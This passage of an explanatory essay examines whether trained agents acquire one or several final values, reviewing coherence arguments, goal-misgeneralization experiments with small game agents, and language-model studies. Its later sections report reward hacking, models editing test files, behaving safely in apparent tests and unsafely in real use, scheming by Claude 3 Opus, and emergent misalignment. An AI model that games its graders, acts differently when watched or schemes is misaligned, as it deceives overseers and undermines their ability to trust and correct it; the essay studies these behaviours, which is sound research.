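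This counts as a loss only because the outing is on Saturday. If the agent could enjoy B at work every day and A at home every evening, the fees would buy what it liked best in each place, and paying them would not be foolish.

An agent that looks ahead can avoid the pump. At work on Friday, it knows that it will buy A back that evening, so exchanging the ticket would cost it £2 and leave it with A again. The same reasoning applies on the other days. But suppose the dealer at work offers a B ticket that nobody can exchange. The agent would take it. At home on Sunday evening, it can foresee this, so it would pay £1 to make its A ticket unexchangeable, much as people who love Oreos keep them out of the house. It ends the week with A and £1 less, when it could have kept A without paying.

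*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the textbook money pump, in which an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A pays to trade around the circle and ends up poorer. Many writers on AI safety generalise from such cases, arguing that an agent whose choices don't fit a single utility function risks giving up things it values and getting nothing in return. They expect advanced AIs to avoid such losses and therefore to act as if they maximised one utility function, and they often cite "coherence theorems" in support.

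### Thornley's reply

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that none of the theorems they cite proves this. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet the first four of the conditions that Bowling and colleagues later used. It does not involve losses or exploitation. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns policies that do worse than an alternative in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

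Money-pump arguments might supply the missing step, but they rest on assumptions of their own. Thornley concentrates on completeness, the condition that an agent either prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg may not change this. An indifferent person would prefer the egg with the dollar, so Thornley calls this lack of preference a preferential gap instead.

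A dealer could try to exploit the gap. The person starts with the egg and a dollar, exchanges them for the album, and then exchanges the album for the egg alone. Neither exchange goes against the person's preferences, but the person has lost a dollar. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. The person has already turned down the egg and the dollar, so they refuse the egg alone and keep the album. If the person knows which trades are coming, can plan ahead and has transitive preferences, the policy prevents every loss of this kind and never requires a choice that goes against a preference.

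An agent with gaps loses nothing by following the policy, but an agent with shifting weights sometimes has to act against its current preference. At home on Monday evening, the second agent prefers A, even after paying for it. The policy would still forbid it to buy A back, because A with £2 less is worse than the A it gave up that morning for nothing more than a change of mood.

Some readers thought Thornley had attacked too narrow a definition of "coherence theorem". They use the term for any result showing that an agent that avoids a certain kind of loss has a certain kind of consistency. Thornley's central point holds under this broader definition too, because how much consistency an agent needs still depends on which losses it must avoid and what other ways it has to avoid them.

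Gaps in preferences are also hard to detect from choices. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) represents incomplete preferences with several utility functions instead of one, and points out that the data developers use for alignment usually comes from people who had to pick one of two answers. Someone who finds the answers incomparable cannot say so and may look inconsistent.

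### A contract between drives

Thornley's policy avoids definite losses, but an agent with gaps might still miss out on gains. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue this in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) with the example of a pizza they have to share. Their default is cheese. They receive offers to swap their current pizza for a randomly chosen one, and accept only if both prefer it.

| Pizza | Worth to David | Worth to John |
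|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose each of these changes is offered on 10 of the next 100 evenings, as the last offer of the night. If both give up their vetoes, David gains 2 from each of the 10 changes to anchovy and loses 1 from each of the 10 changes to pepperoni, for a total gain of 10. John loses 1 from each change to anchovy and gains 2 from each change to pepperoni, so he also gains 10. Over the 100 evenings, they eat anchovy as often as before, but have pepperoni instead of mushroom ten times.

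The contract needs adjusting if the offers are unequal. If the offer to swap anchovy for pepperoni comes up 20 times, David's gains and losses cancel out. The two can then agree to toss a coin when they sign, with David giving up his veto only if it lands heads. On average, each gains 10 again.

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that drives with vetoes over one another have an incentive to make such agreements until one utility function describes the whole agent. They list several weaknesses in the argument. It requires both parties to expect the same offers and to agree on how to share the gains, and this simple version has them plan ahead when they sign but not when they trade. Critics add that the agent misses gains because it rejects every offer the two disagree about, and that it could adopt a better rule while keeping its preferences incomplete.

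### Fixing an exchange rate and merging into one value

Suppose David and John sign. One utility function would then describe their joint choices, ranking sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. But David would still like anchovy more than pepperoni, and John would still like anchovy less than mushroom. If they were drives in a single agent, both drives would still exist.

The agent with the tickets can protect itself in the same way. If it gives company and accomplishment a weight of 2.5 each, both at home and at work, then A and B are both worth 7.5, and it will not pay to exchange either ticket. It still wants both company and accomplishment for their own sakes, like the agent that cares about friends and concerts at a fixed rate. The only change is that it now trades one for the other at the same rate at home and at work.

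Merging the drives would be a different change. The agent might decide that all it ever wanted from company and accomplishment was approval. If it then learned that it could get approval without them and gave up both, it would have one final value.

The agent could stop the money pump either by merging its drives or by fixing an exchange rate between them, so the threat of losing £10 gives it no reason to prefer merging. A successful coherence argument would show that a capable agent's choices fit one utility function, but an agent like that could still want several things.

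### How much pressure there is

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) argues that coherence arguments suggest some pressure on advanced AIs to satisfy the axioms of expected utility, but don't imply that they must. The size of the pressure depends on whether inconsistency leaves the agent worse off. Training penalises only inconsistencies that lower reward in the situations it covers, and an AI whose preferences in coding tasks conflict with its preferences in conversations may never meet anyone who exploits the conflict.

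Language models still make inconsistent choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) studied seven models on four tasks and found that a mixture of several consistent rankings often explained the inconsistencies better than one utility function. A mixture can easily produce circular preferences. If a model uses each of three rankings a third of the time (A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B), it will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times out of three. The rankings might come from different values or from different ideas of what the user wants to hear.

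Greater ability may not remove inconsistency. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides an AI's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

An AI that always picks the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question has high bias, as one would expect of an agent pursuing the wrong goal. If its answer changes between attempts, it has high variance. In an artificial test environment, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew. This counts against the idea that larger models automatically come to pursue one goal efficiently. It is weak evidence for plural values, though, because an agent that pursued a single goal unreliably would also have high variance.

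### What reflection might do

In May 2026 Mallen wrote that the behavioral selection model leaves out reflection and deliberation, which might be the main cause of AI motivations. Oliver Habryka had made the same criticism in a comment on the original essay. An AI that thinks about what it wants could change its priorities without any reward.

Redwood Research gives two reasons to expect fitness-seeking motives to lose out in this process. First, an AI that wants a high reward on its current task has little interest in what it will want next year, while an AI with even a slight long-term goal has reason to preserve it. Second, concepts like reward apply poorly to unfamiliar choices, such as what to do with complete control over the reward process. A drive that dominated throughout training could therefore give way to one that had hardly mattered. The agent might then have one value, or several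 long-term ones.

If one copy of an AI adopts an ambitious goal, it might pass that goal on to the other copies, since they may share notes or a memory. Redwood Research cites a period when the chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" as a similar case of a trait spreading. Mallen also notes that culture, not only selection among our ancestors, explains much of what people want. Through culture, people have found new things to care about as well as reasons to abandon old ones, so its influence on AIs need not reduce the number of their values.

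Reflection can merge drives by reinterpreting them. Someone brought up to keep promises, tell the truth and share may come to see these as three separate duties, or as three ways of making people happy. In the second case, three final values become means to a single one, people's happiness. Someone might also decide that a fear of spiders is a real dislike worth respecting, or a reflex to get rid of. The strength of the original drives doesn't settle which interpretation a person adopts, since a philosophical argument heard last week can override a habit from childhood.

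Some supporters of shard theory think the part of the mind that plans has its own aim, which is to satisfy all the drives as well as possible. Whether this would reduce the agent to one final value depends on what the planner would do if it could edit the drives. If it aimed only at satisfaction, it would replace the love of friends, which is hard to satisfy, with a drive that is easy to satisfy, such as a love of pebbles if the agent lived on a pebble beach. If it refused because the friends would then go unloved, it would be acting on the drives themselves, and the agent would still have as many values as before.

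## What small agents trained from scratch learn to pursue

The closest real counterparts to the pebble collector are small networks that start from random parameters and earn reward for one thing. Since about 2021, researchers have trained such networks on simple games, then changed the games to see what the networks had learned to pursue.

### Running past the coin

In CoinRun, a video game, the player starts at the left of a level, dodges monsters and lava, and tries to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The agent earned 10 points for getting the coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was at the right-hand end of every level, next to a wall.

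The researchers then stopped the training and moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralization. It happens when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one it was rewarded for.

An agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident, so a raw success rate can mislead. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a crude program that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the end wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it. Langosco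 and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than an agent that ignored coins would have, so it may have kept a weak attraction to the coin.

To test whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went through and kept going. Training had also produced a critic, a part of the network that forecasts reward. Its forecasts peaked just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to these forecasts. The critic and the policy had thus learned different substitutes for the coin, but this doesn't give the agent two values, because the critic only guides training and the policy alone chooses the actions.

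CoinRun therefore suggests that the agent learned a single substitute goal. The levels varied widely, but moving right led to reward in all of them, so training consistently reinforced a drive to move right, much as it would reinforce a drive towards pebbles in the pebble collector.

### How long a substitute survives

Varying the coin's position a little during training can remove the substitute goal. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough to make an agent pursue them anywhere.

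Other substitutes are harder to train away. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that usually lay in the top-left corner of a maze. The mouse kept heading for the corner unless the cheese lay elsewhere in about 10% of the training mazes. When the cheese usually lay on a dish instead, separating the two in about 1% of mazes was enough for the mouse to learn to pursue the cheese itself.

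A few mazes with the cheese away from the corner may not be enough to change a mouse that always goes to the corner. If the best possible score in any maze is 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes, this mouse scores on average at most 0.01 less than a perfect cheese-seeker. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best score can therefore leave it still seeking the corner.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training agents mainly on the mazes where they fell furthest short of the best achievable score. An agent that heads for the corner does badly when the cheese is elsewhere, so those mazes came up more often in training. The agent then learned to pursue the cheese even when only 1% of the mazes available for training had it outside the corner. This fits Mallen and Shlegeris's account of selection, in which a drive is most likely to disappear if it sometimes reduces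 reward.

### More keys than chests

The experiment by Langosco and colleagues that most suggests plural values placed an agent in a maze with keys and chests. Each key opened one chest, and the agent earned reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, but the test mazes reversed that ratio, so half the keys in them were useless.

Langosco and colleagues report that the agent routinely went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in the corner of the screen. The paper gives no rate for this behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built a similar game, with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training mazes and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test. Ordinary training again produced agents that overvalued keys, until the share of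 training mazes with surplus keys reached about 10%.

In CoinRun's training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so the agent could learn to pursue either. In the task with keys and chests, picking up a key is a separate event from opening a chest, and only a means to it. But while chests were plentiful, every key led to a reward, so the agent had no reason to leave one behind. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were also easier to learn from because the agent succeeded at collecting them more often than at opening chests.

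An agent that collects useless keys seems to treat a means as an end. Since it also opens chests, it might have two final values, even though nobody rewarded it for collecting keys.

### Cheese and the corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) looked for two drives inside one network, which Langosco and colleagues had trained to control a mouse in a maze. Turner, who supervised the 2023 work, counts the result as support for shard theory. The mouse earned 10 points for reaching the cheese, which ended the episode. During training the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares of a 25 × 25 grid, but in the test it could be anywhere.

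Mini and colleagues analysed about 5,000 test mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverged. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. In many of the other mazes, it went towards the corner even though the cheese was visible.

Someone who always guessed "cheese" would therefore be right 71.4% of the time, while a formula based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was far from the corner, when it was many steps from the fork, and when it was far from the fork in a straight line. The last effect is odd for an agent that only wants to reach cheese quickly, since the mouse can't walk through walls and only the number of steps should matter.

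Langosco and colleagues had also trained mice with cheese regions of different sizes. When the region was only 1 × 1 or 2 × 2 squares, the mouse did not go for cheese outside the top-right area. As the region grew, mice got better at finding cheese anywhere, but the corner still influenced them somewhat until the region was quite large. Mice thus seem to become influenced by both the corner and the cheese when the corner is a good but imperfect guide to where the cheese is.

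### Inside the network

About halfway through, the mouse's network represents the picture of the maze as 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels whose high values tracked the cheese's location.

To check whether the network used these channels, the researchers replaced their values with ones recorded in another maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour largely, though not entirely, through the cheese's position. The effect was much smaller when averaged over every open square instead of just the forks. Action probabilities then changed by 1.26% when the cheese's position differed and 0.88% when it was the same.

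Mini and colleagues could also steer the mouse by setting a single number in one channel to 5.5. The mouse then often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Steering worked less well for places far from the usual route to the corner. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must track the cheese's location too.

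They then tried to adjust the two attractions separately. They recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze, and subtracting the difference from its activity as the mouse moved made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese. They also recorded how the activity changed when the maze's path reached further into the corner, and adding that difference drew the mouse towards the corner. Both changes worked when applied together, which suggests that the two attractions are at least partly separate.

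Each difference worked in only one direction, however. Adding the cheese difference did not make the mouse keener on cheese, and subtracting the corner difference did not make it less keen on the corner. Subtracting the cheese difference often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture, so it may have hidden the cheese from the mouse without changing how strongly cheese attracted it.

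*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a later study of the same mouse, examined the network's last convolutional layer. Many channels there indicate a direction, such as up or right. When the cheese is outside the region where it appeared in training, they often indicate the path to the top right. The network has apparently begun to select one destination by this layer, so any competition between cheese and corner probably happens in earlier layers.

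### Two influences or two values?

The mouse has two values in Pope and Turner's loose sense, because cheese and the corner both influence its choices and the strength of each influence depends on the maze. The network started with no motives and learned both values from a reward given only for reaching the cheese, with the discount factor slightly favoring speed. This is good evidence for the third step of the case for plural values, if values are understood in this loose sense.

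The stricter definition requires the mouse to pursue both the cheese and the corner for their own sake. The mouse may want only cheese and go to the corner because cheese is usually there. The channels are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, since they register cheese even when it is far from the corner. The mouse also tends to go towards the corner in mazes with no cheese.

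But the test of cutting the link requires an agent that has detected the change and had time to adjust. Langosco and colleagues' networks choose each move from a single image and have no memory of earlier ones, so the mouse can't discover that the corner no longer brings cheese, and the key collector can't learn from experience that its spare keys open nothing. The image does show both the collector's keys and the remaining chests, but training never included a surplus of keys, so the network did not need to learn to compare the two numbers.

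So these agents could have several final values, or they could have habits that nothing can correct. Asking which may not make sense if a network this simple can't represent one thing as a means to another. A better subject would be an agent with a memory, like Branwen's lever-puller, that had learned to change its behavior when something stopped bringing reward. If it kept visiting the corner long after finding it empty, but gave up other things that had stopped bringing reward, habit would be a poor explanation.

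### Old attractions after new training

In the same paper, Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Following either colour or shape would have earned the reward in training, and this agent mostly followed colour.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied such choices on a much larger scale. They trained 12 agents from scratch, each to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross or a blue diamond. They then trained copies of each agent to reach a second object, which made 108 agents in total. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the right object and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. They tested each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen.

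The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent and assumed that the agent would usually choose the higher-scoring object. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the pairs left out of the fitting. This consistency doesn't settle how many values the agents had.

The second round of training is more informative. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still pursued blue things and diamonds, as well as crosses. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses became more attracted to red, but was much less attracted to crosses than an agent trained only on red crosses.

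Brown and Young explain both results with a simple model. An object's score is its colour's score plus its shape's score. Training raises the scores of the rewarded colour and shape until the object's total reaches a fixed level. Suppose that level is 10, all scores start at 0, and colour and shape always rise by equal amounts.

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
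| Blue diamond, then red cross | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 7.5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 7.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |

In the third row, the agent already gives red a score of 5 when it starts training on red crosses. The total needs to rise by only 5 more, so the cross gets 2.5. The last two rows differ only in the order of training. In the fitted model, crosses count for about twice as much as red. Order affected the agents, but a version of the model that ignored order predicted their choices almost as well. All the agents shared one network design and one learning algorithm, and Brown and Young trained each agent only once.

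The attraction to blue diamonds lasted because the mazes in the second round of training contained only red crosses, which gave the agent no chance to waste time on anything blue. One scalar signal thus left the agent with two attractions, but the experimenters had used it to reward two different objects, one after the other. The agents with a single round of training are closer to the pebble collector. An agent trained only on red crosses may be attracted to red things and to crosses separately, or just to whatever looks most like a red cross, and its choices between pairs of objects are not enough to tell which.

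### When the reward pays for means

Marklund and colleagues describe a different case, in which an agent comes to pursue a means because the reward function directly rewards it. They show that even a small reward for the means can have terrible results.

The example has three states. An agent in the common state gets a reward of 0 per step. If it tries to leave, it has only a small chance at each step of reaching the instrumental goal, where it loses 1 point per step. It can stay there or move on to the terminal goal, which gives it a large reward, M, and immediately returns it to the common state.

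Suppose M is 100 and the chance of leaving the common state is 1% per step. A full round takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state. The agent gets 100 − 1 = 99 points per round, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best it can do. Now suppose the designer mistakenly gives the agent 5 points for each step at the instrumental goal.

| What the agent does | True reward per step | Mistaken reward per step |
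|---|---|---|
| Keeps going round | 99 / 102 ≈ 0.97 | 105 / 102 ≈ 1.03 |
| Stays at the instrumental goal | −1 | 5 |

By the mistaken reward, the agent should stay at the instrumental goal forever. By the true reward, nothing could be worse.

Marklund and colleagues define the mistake as mixing a state's reward with its value in the technical sense, which here is a forecast of how much better than average the future will be from that state:

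mistaken reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

Here β is between 0 and 1, and rescaling the result or adding a constant makes no difference. They prove that for any fixed β above 0, the best policy under the mistaken reward is the worst one under the true reward, provided that M is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough. More generally, they expect trouble when the agent can't often return to high-reward states but can often return to low-reward states that lead to them.

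This mistake is easy to make when a reward model learns from people's choices. Someone comparing two short clips of a game may prefer the one that ends with the player near a key, because they expect the player to pick it up. The usual method assumes that people judge only what happens in the clip, so the reward model learns to give reward for being near the key. In one experiment with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. It could collect reward there indefinitely, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game.

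The agent on the ladder and the agent with too many keys both seem to have mistaken a means for an end, but for different reasons. The first agent received learned reward for standing on the ladder, so even an agent that cared only about reward would have stayed there. If it had come to value both ladders and finished levels for their own sake, its reward would already have contained both. The other agent got no reward for keys, and collecting useless ones slightly delayed its reward for chests. Its interest in keys must have come from how it learned, and the case for plural values depends on evidence of this kind.

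## What language models trained on reward show

The mouse in the maze couldn't represent one thing as a means to another, so researchers couldn't tell its values from its habits. Cutting the link between a means and its end works much better as a test on a language model, which can change its plans when told that a test no longer counts. But language models are much less useful for finding out where values come from, because they are trained on an enormous amount of human writing before they receive their first reward.

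### What the model brings to training

A chatbot might comfort the bereaved, refuse to help poisoners and write code carefully. Its kindness may come from novels and letters in the pretraining text, its refusals from example conversations used in fine-tuning, and its care from rewards for working code. But all three could also come from the pretraining text alone, and someone who sees only the finished chatbot can't tell which explanation is right.

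The earlier stages of training seem to matter a great deal. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared the preferences of 23 models and found that larger models ranked outcomes more alike, even across model families. They suspect this is because developers pretrain on much of the same text. Google DeepMind's interpretability team attributes the safety properties of Gemini models to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example responses.

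Researchers can partly separate the effects of reward from those of pretraining by comparing closely related models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and pretraining. After pretraining, DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on example responses and R1-Zero only by reinforcement learning. Differences in how often the two models cheat can't come from pretraining, but they may come from something in the later training other than reward.

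*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares four pairs of models, where the second model in each pair is the first with further training in reasoning. Averaged over the pairs, this training raised the rate of specification gaming in all but one of the test environments. The relative increase averaged 43% outside coding and 301% in coding, so a model that had cheated in 10% of attempts would then cheat in about 14% outside coding and 40% in coding. The paper suggests that the increase was larger in coding because many of the training tasks involved code.

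This fits the idea that reward strengthens a drive most in situations like the ones where it was useful. But this kind of comparison can't show that reward created the drive. A model that has read about students who cheat may already have been inclined to cheat a little.

### How far narrow training spreads

Training a model to behave badly in one subject can change its behaviour in others, which suggests that training doesn't only build drives for the situations it covers. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on coding answers that contained security flaws, which the users hadn't requested and the answers didn't mention. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

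The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, with no reward. Supervised fine-tuning makes a given response more likely, as a reward of 1 would, but someone other than the model writes the response. The experiment is therefore a reasonable but imperfect guide to what reward might do.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also lead a model to give misaligned answers. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on unusual tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The resulting model gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while a model trained on popular tastes did not.

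Fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject damages its answers to some questions more than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on narrow subjects, including risky financial advice, and then scored how harmless their answers were. Scores could range from 73 for one question to 99 for another. They compared these with the scores of the same models straight after pretraining, before the models had learned to act as assistants. On a set of 1,414 everyday questions, the average correlation was 0.30, so the pretrained models' scores accounted for only about 9% (0.30 squared) of the variation between questions.

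Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from Stack Exchange. Training on the most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most popular answers caused some. Some of the misalignment may therefore have spread because fine-tuning weakened earlier safety training and let patterns from pretraining resurface, not because it strengthened a motive to do harm.

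A common explanation of emergent misalignment is that the model has learned many characters from text, and training on insecure code strengthens the kind of character who would write it. That character then affects the model's answers about medicine and history too. This explanation counts against the view that each kind of experience builds a separate drive, but not against plural values, because a single character can want several things, as most people do.

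### Good in chat, bad in code

Training can also leave bad behaviour confined to certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and included a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were safe and contained no fish. They then asked it general questions with and without a reference to fish or the sea. In another experiment, they trained on a mix of insecure code and helpful chat, then asked questions with and without an instruction to write the answer as a Python string.

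| Bad examples in the training data | Misaligned answers to ordinary prompts | Misaligned answers to prompts with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes | 0% | 8.7% when the user is bored on a fishing trip |
| 20% insecure code | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code | under 0.4% | 25.0% |

The training still had broad effects, with misaligned answers going well beyond poisonous recipes and insecure code, but these answers appeared mainly when something in the prompt resembled the bad examples. Adding good examples seems to have limited them in this way. When good and bad examples come in recognisably different forms, the network can fit both by learning when to behave badly, whereas data with only bad examples doesn't tie bad behaviour to any context.

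The best-known case involving reward comes from Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025). Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found that when models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, rewarding the cheating could lead to much broader misalignment. After further training on human preferences, one model was still misaligned, but only in some contexts. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes this model as a relatively natural example of an AI that cares about cheating when it codes and behaves well when it chats.

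This supports the third step of the case for plural values if "value" means anything that influences choice in a particular context. It is weaker evidence that a model has several final values, because a model whose only final value was satisfying its scorer would also cheat where cheating raised its score and behave well where people judged its manners. The developers also scored different qualities in different settings, so two separate values would reflect two separate measures, even though each reward was a single number.

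IBM researchers deliberately produced a similar split in one of the four "vulnerability games" described in *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*. Models received harmful and harmless requests in different styles, and learned to behave safely in what looked like tests and unsafely in what looked like real use.

Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, may come closer to having two final values. It rarely schemed, but when it did, it was sometimes to protect animal welfare and sometimes to protect its long-run harmlessness. Mallen and Shlegeris note that it may have cared about both throughout, with each value affecting its behavior only where it was relevant. Either way, it seemed to have two concerns. Neither needs a special explanation in terms of how reward shapes a learner, because Anthropic trains its models to be harmless and human writing often expresses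 concern for animals.

### Changing the instructions instead of the reward

If reward alone determined what a model came to value, changing the instructions during training would make little difference when the responses and their scores stayed the same. Two October 2025 papers, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*, tested a version of this idea with supervised fine-tuning. The researchers trained a model on examples of unwanted behaviour, with an added instruction that asked for that behaviour. They then removed the instruction and looked at what the model had learned.

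In the simplest experiment by Tan and colleagues, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters, and a model trained on these answers learned to do both. When the researchers kept the same answers but added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the model still learned to use capitals but went back to English once the instruction was removed. When the instruction asked for capitals instead, the model kept the Spanish and dropped the capitals.

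The same technique reduced emergent misalignment. When the training prompts included the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", models still learned to write insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers on other topics.

In the second *Inoculation Prompting* paper, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model only on solutions that hardcoded the answers to tests. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct solutions more often after training than before. They suggest that it still learned proper syntax and how to follow instructions from these examples.

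Tan and colleagues think the method works because the instruction makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so training has less to change. In the earlier example of a policy that goes left or right, the push towards the chosen action was 1 minus its probability. By the same formula, if a model would hardcode an answer 10% of the time, training on an example of hardcoding gives a push of 0.9. If an instruction raises that probability to 90%, the push falls to 0.1.

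Wichers and colleagues found evidence for this idea. In four cases, they measured how strongly each instruction produced the unwanted behaviour before training and how well the instruction prevented the model from learning that behaviour. The correlations between the two measures ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The method can be sensitive to wording, though. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery of users who had made mistakes, but it worked much less well when the researchers changed "Behave" to "Respond".

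Inoculation may partly hide a trait in certain contexts instead of preventing the model from learning it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction, then tested it with other instructions. Even the harmless "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" drew misaligned answers from the trained model, but not from the original.

In another of their experiments, the training data included 90 answers that matched facts about Adolf Hitler's life. When models trained without inoculation were asked their name in the format of those answers, they said "Hitler" 31% of the time. The researchers then added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. Most of the resulting models rarely or never said "Hitler" without an instruction, but they said it nearly every time when given the training instruction. Telling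 them never to adopt unexpected characters could also make them say it.

All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, but Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues also reduced emergent misalignment with inoculation in reinforcement learning. The results fit Turner's first premise, that reward changes a model through the update rule rather than giving it a goal. The behavior an update strengthens depends on what the model was already likely to do, which the prompt affects. Two models could therefore receive the same rewards for the same answers and develop different goals.

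### Whether models pursue what graders want

Højmark and colleagues provide some of the strongest evidence that reward can give a model one general motive. Besides the experiment with broken promises, they tested code style, which has no moral significance. For example, a programmer can put text in single or double quotation marks, and the program works either way.

The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader preferred one style and users preferred the other. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. In both cases, a model that cared only about users should use the style that users supposedly preferred, and one that cared only about the grader should use the grader's.

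Højmark and colleagues needed this contrast because an earlier version of the test failed. When they told a model only what one party wanted, it often assumed that the others wanted the same, so a model that started using the grader's favourite style might have been trying to please users.

Researchers tested four versions of o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. When two of these other parties conflicted, the results changed little during training. This suggests that training made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not just to authority. The change was clear on short programming problems but smaller and less certain on longer coding exercises and on tasks that included a moral dilemma.

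Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to cheat by editing test files. Højmark and colleagues taught copies of these models, and of the originals, opposite beliefs about which style of code the grader preferred. They then measured how much more often the models used a style when the grader supposedly liked it.

| Model | Shift towards the grader's style before learning to cheat | After |
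|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 percentage points | 86 percentage points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 percentage points | 15 percentage points |

The documents never mentioned test files. If the models had learned only to edit tests, their coding preferences would not have come to depend more on the grader. At least in gpt-oss-120b, rewarding one kind of cheating seems to have strengthened a general tendency to do what graders like. This is expected if a motive that helps in many tasks displaces narrower ones.

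Like the broken promises, this doesn't prove that the model has a single final value. The model may please the grader as a means to some other end, and it never has to choose between the task and its reward. The tests also cover only coding, and the evidence that the tendency grows during ordinary training comes from a single run.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can be a misleading guide to their motives. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning.

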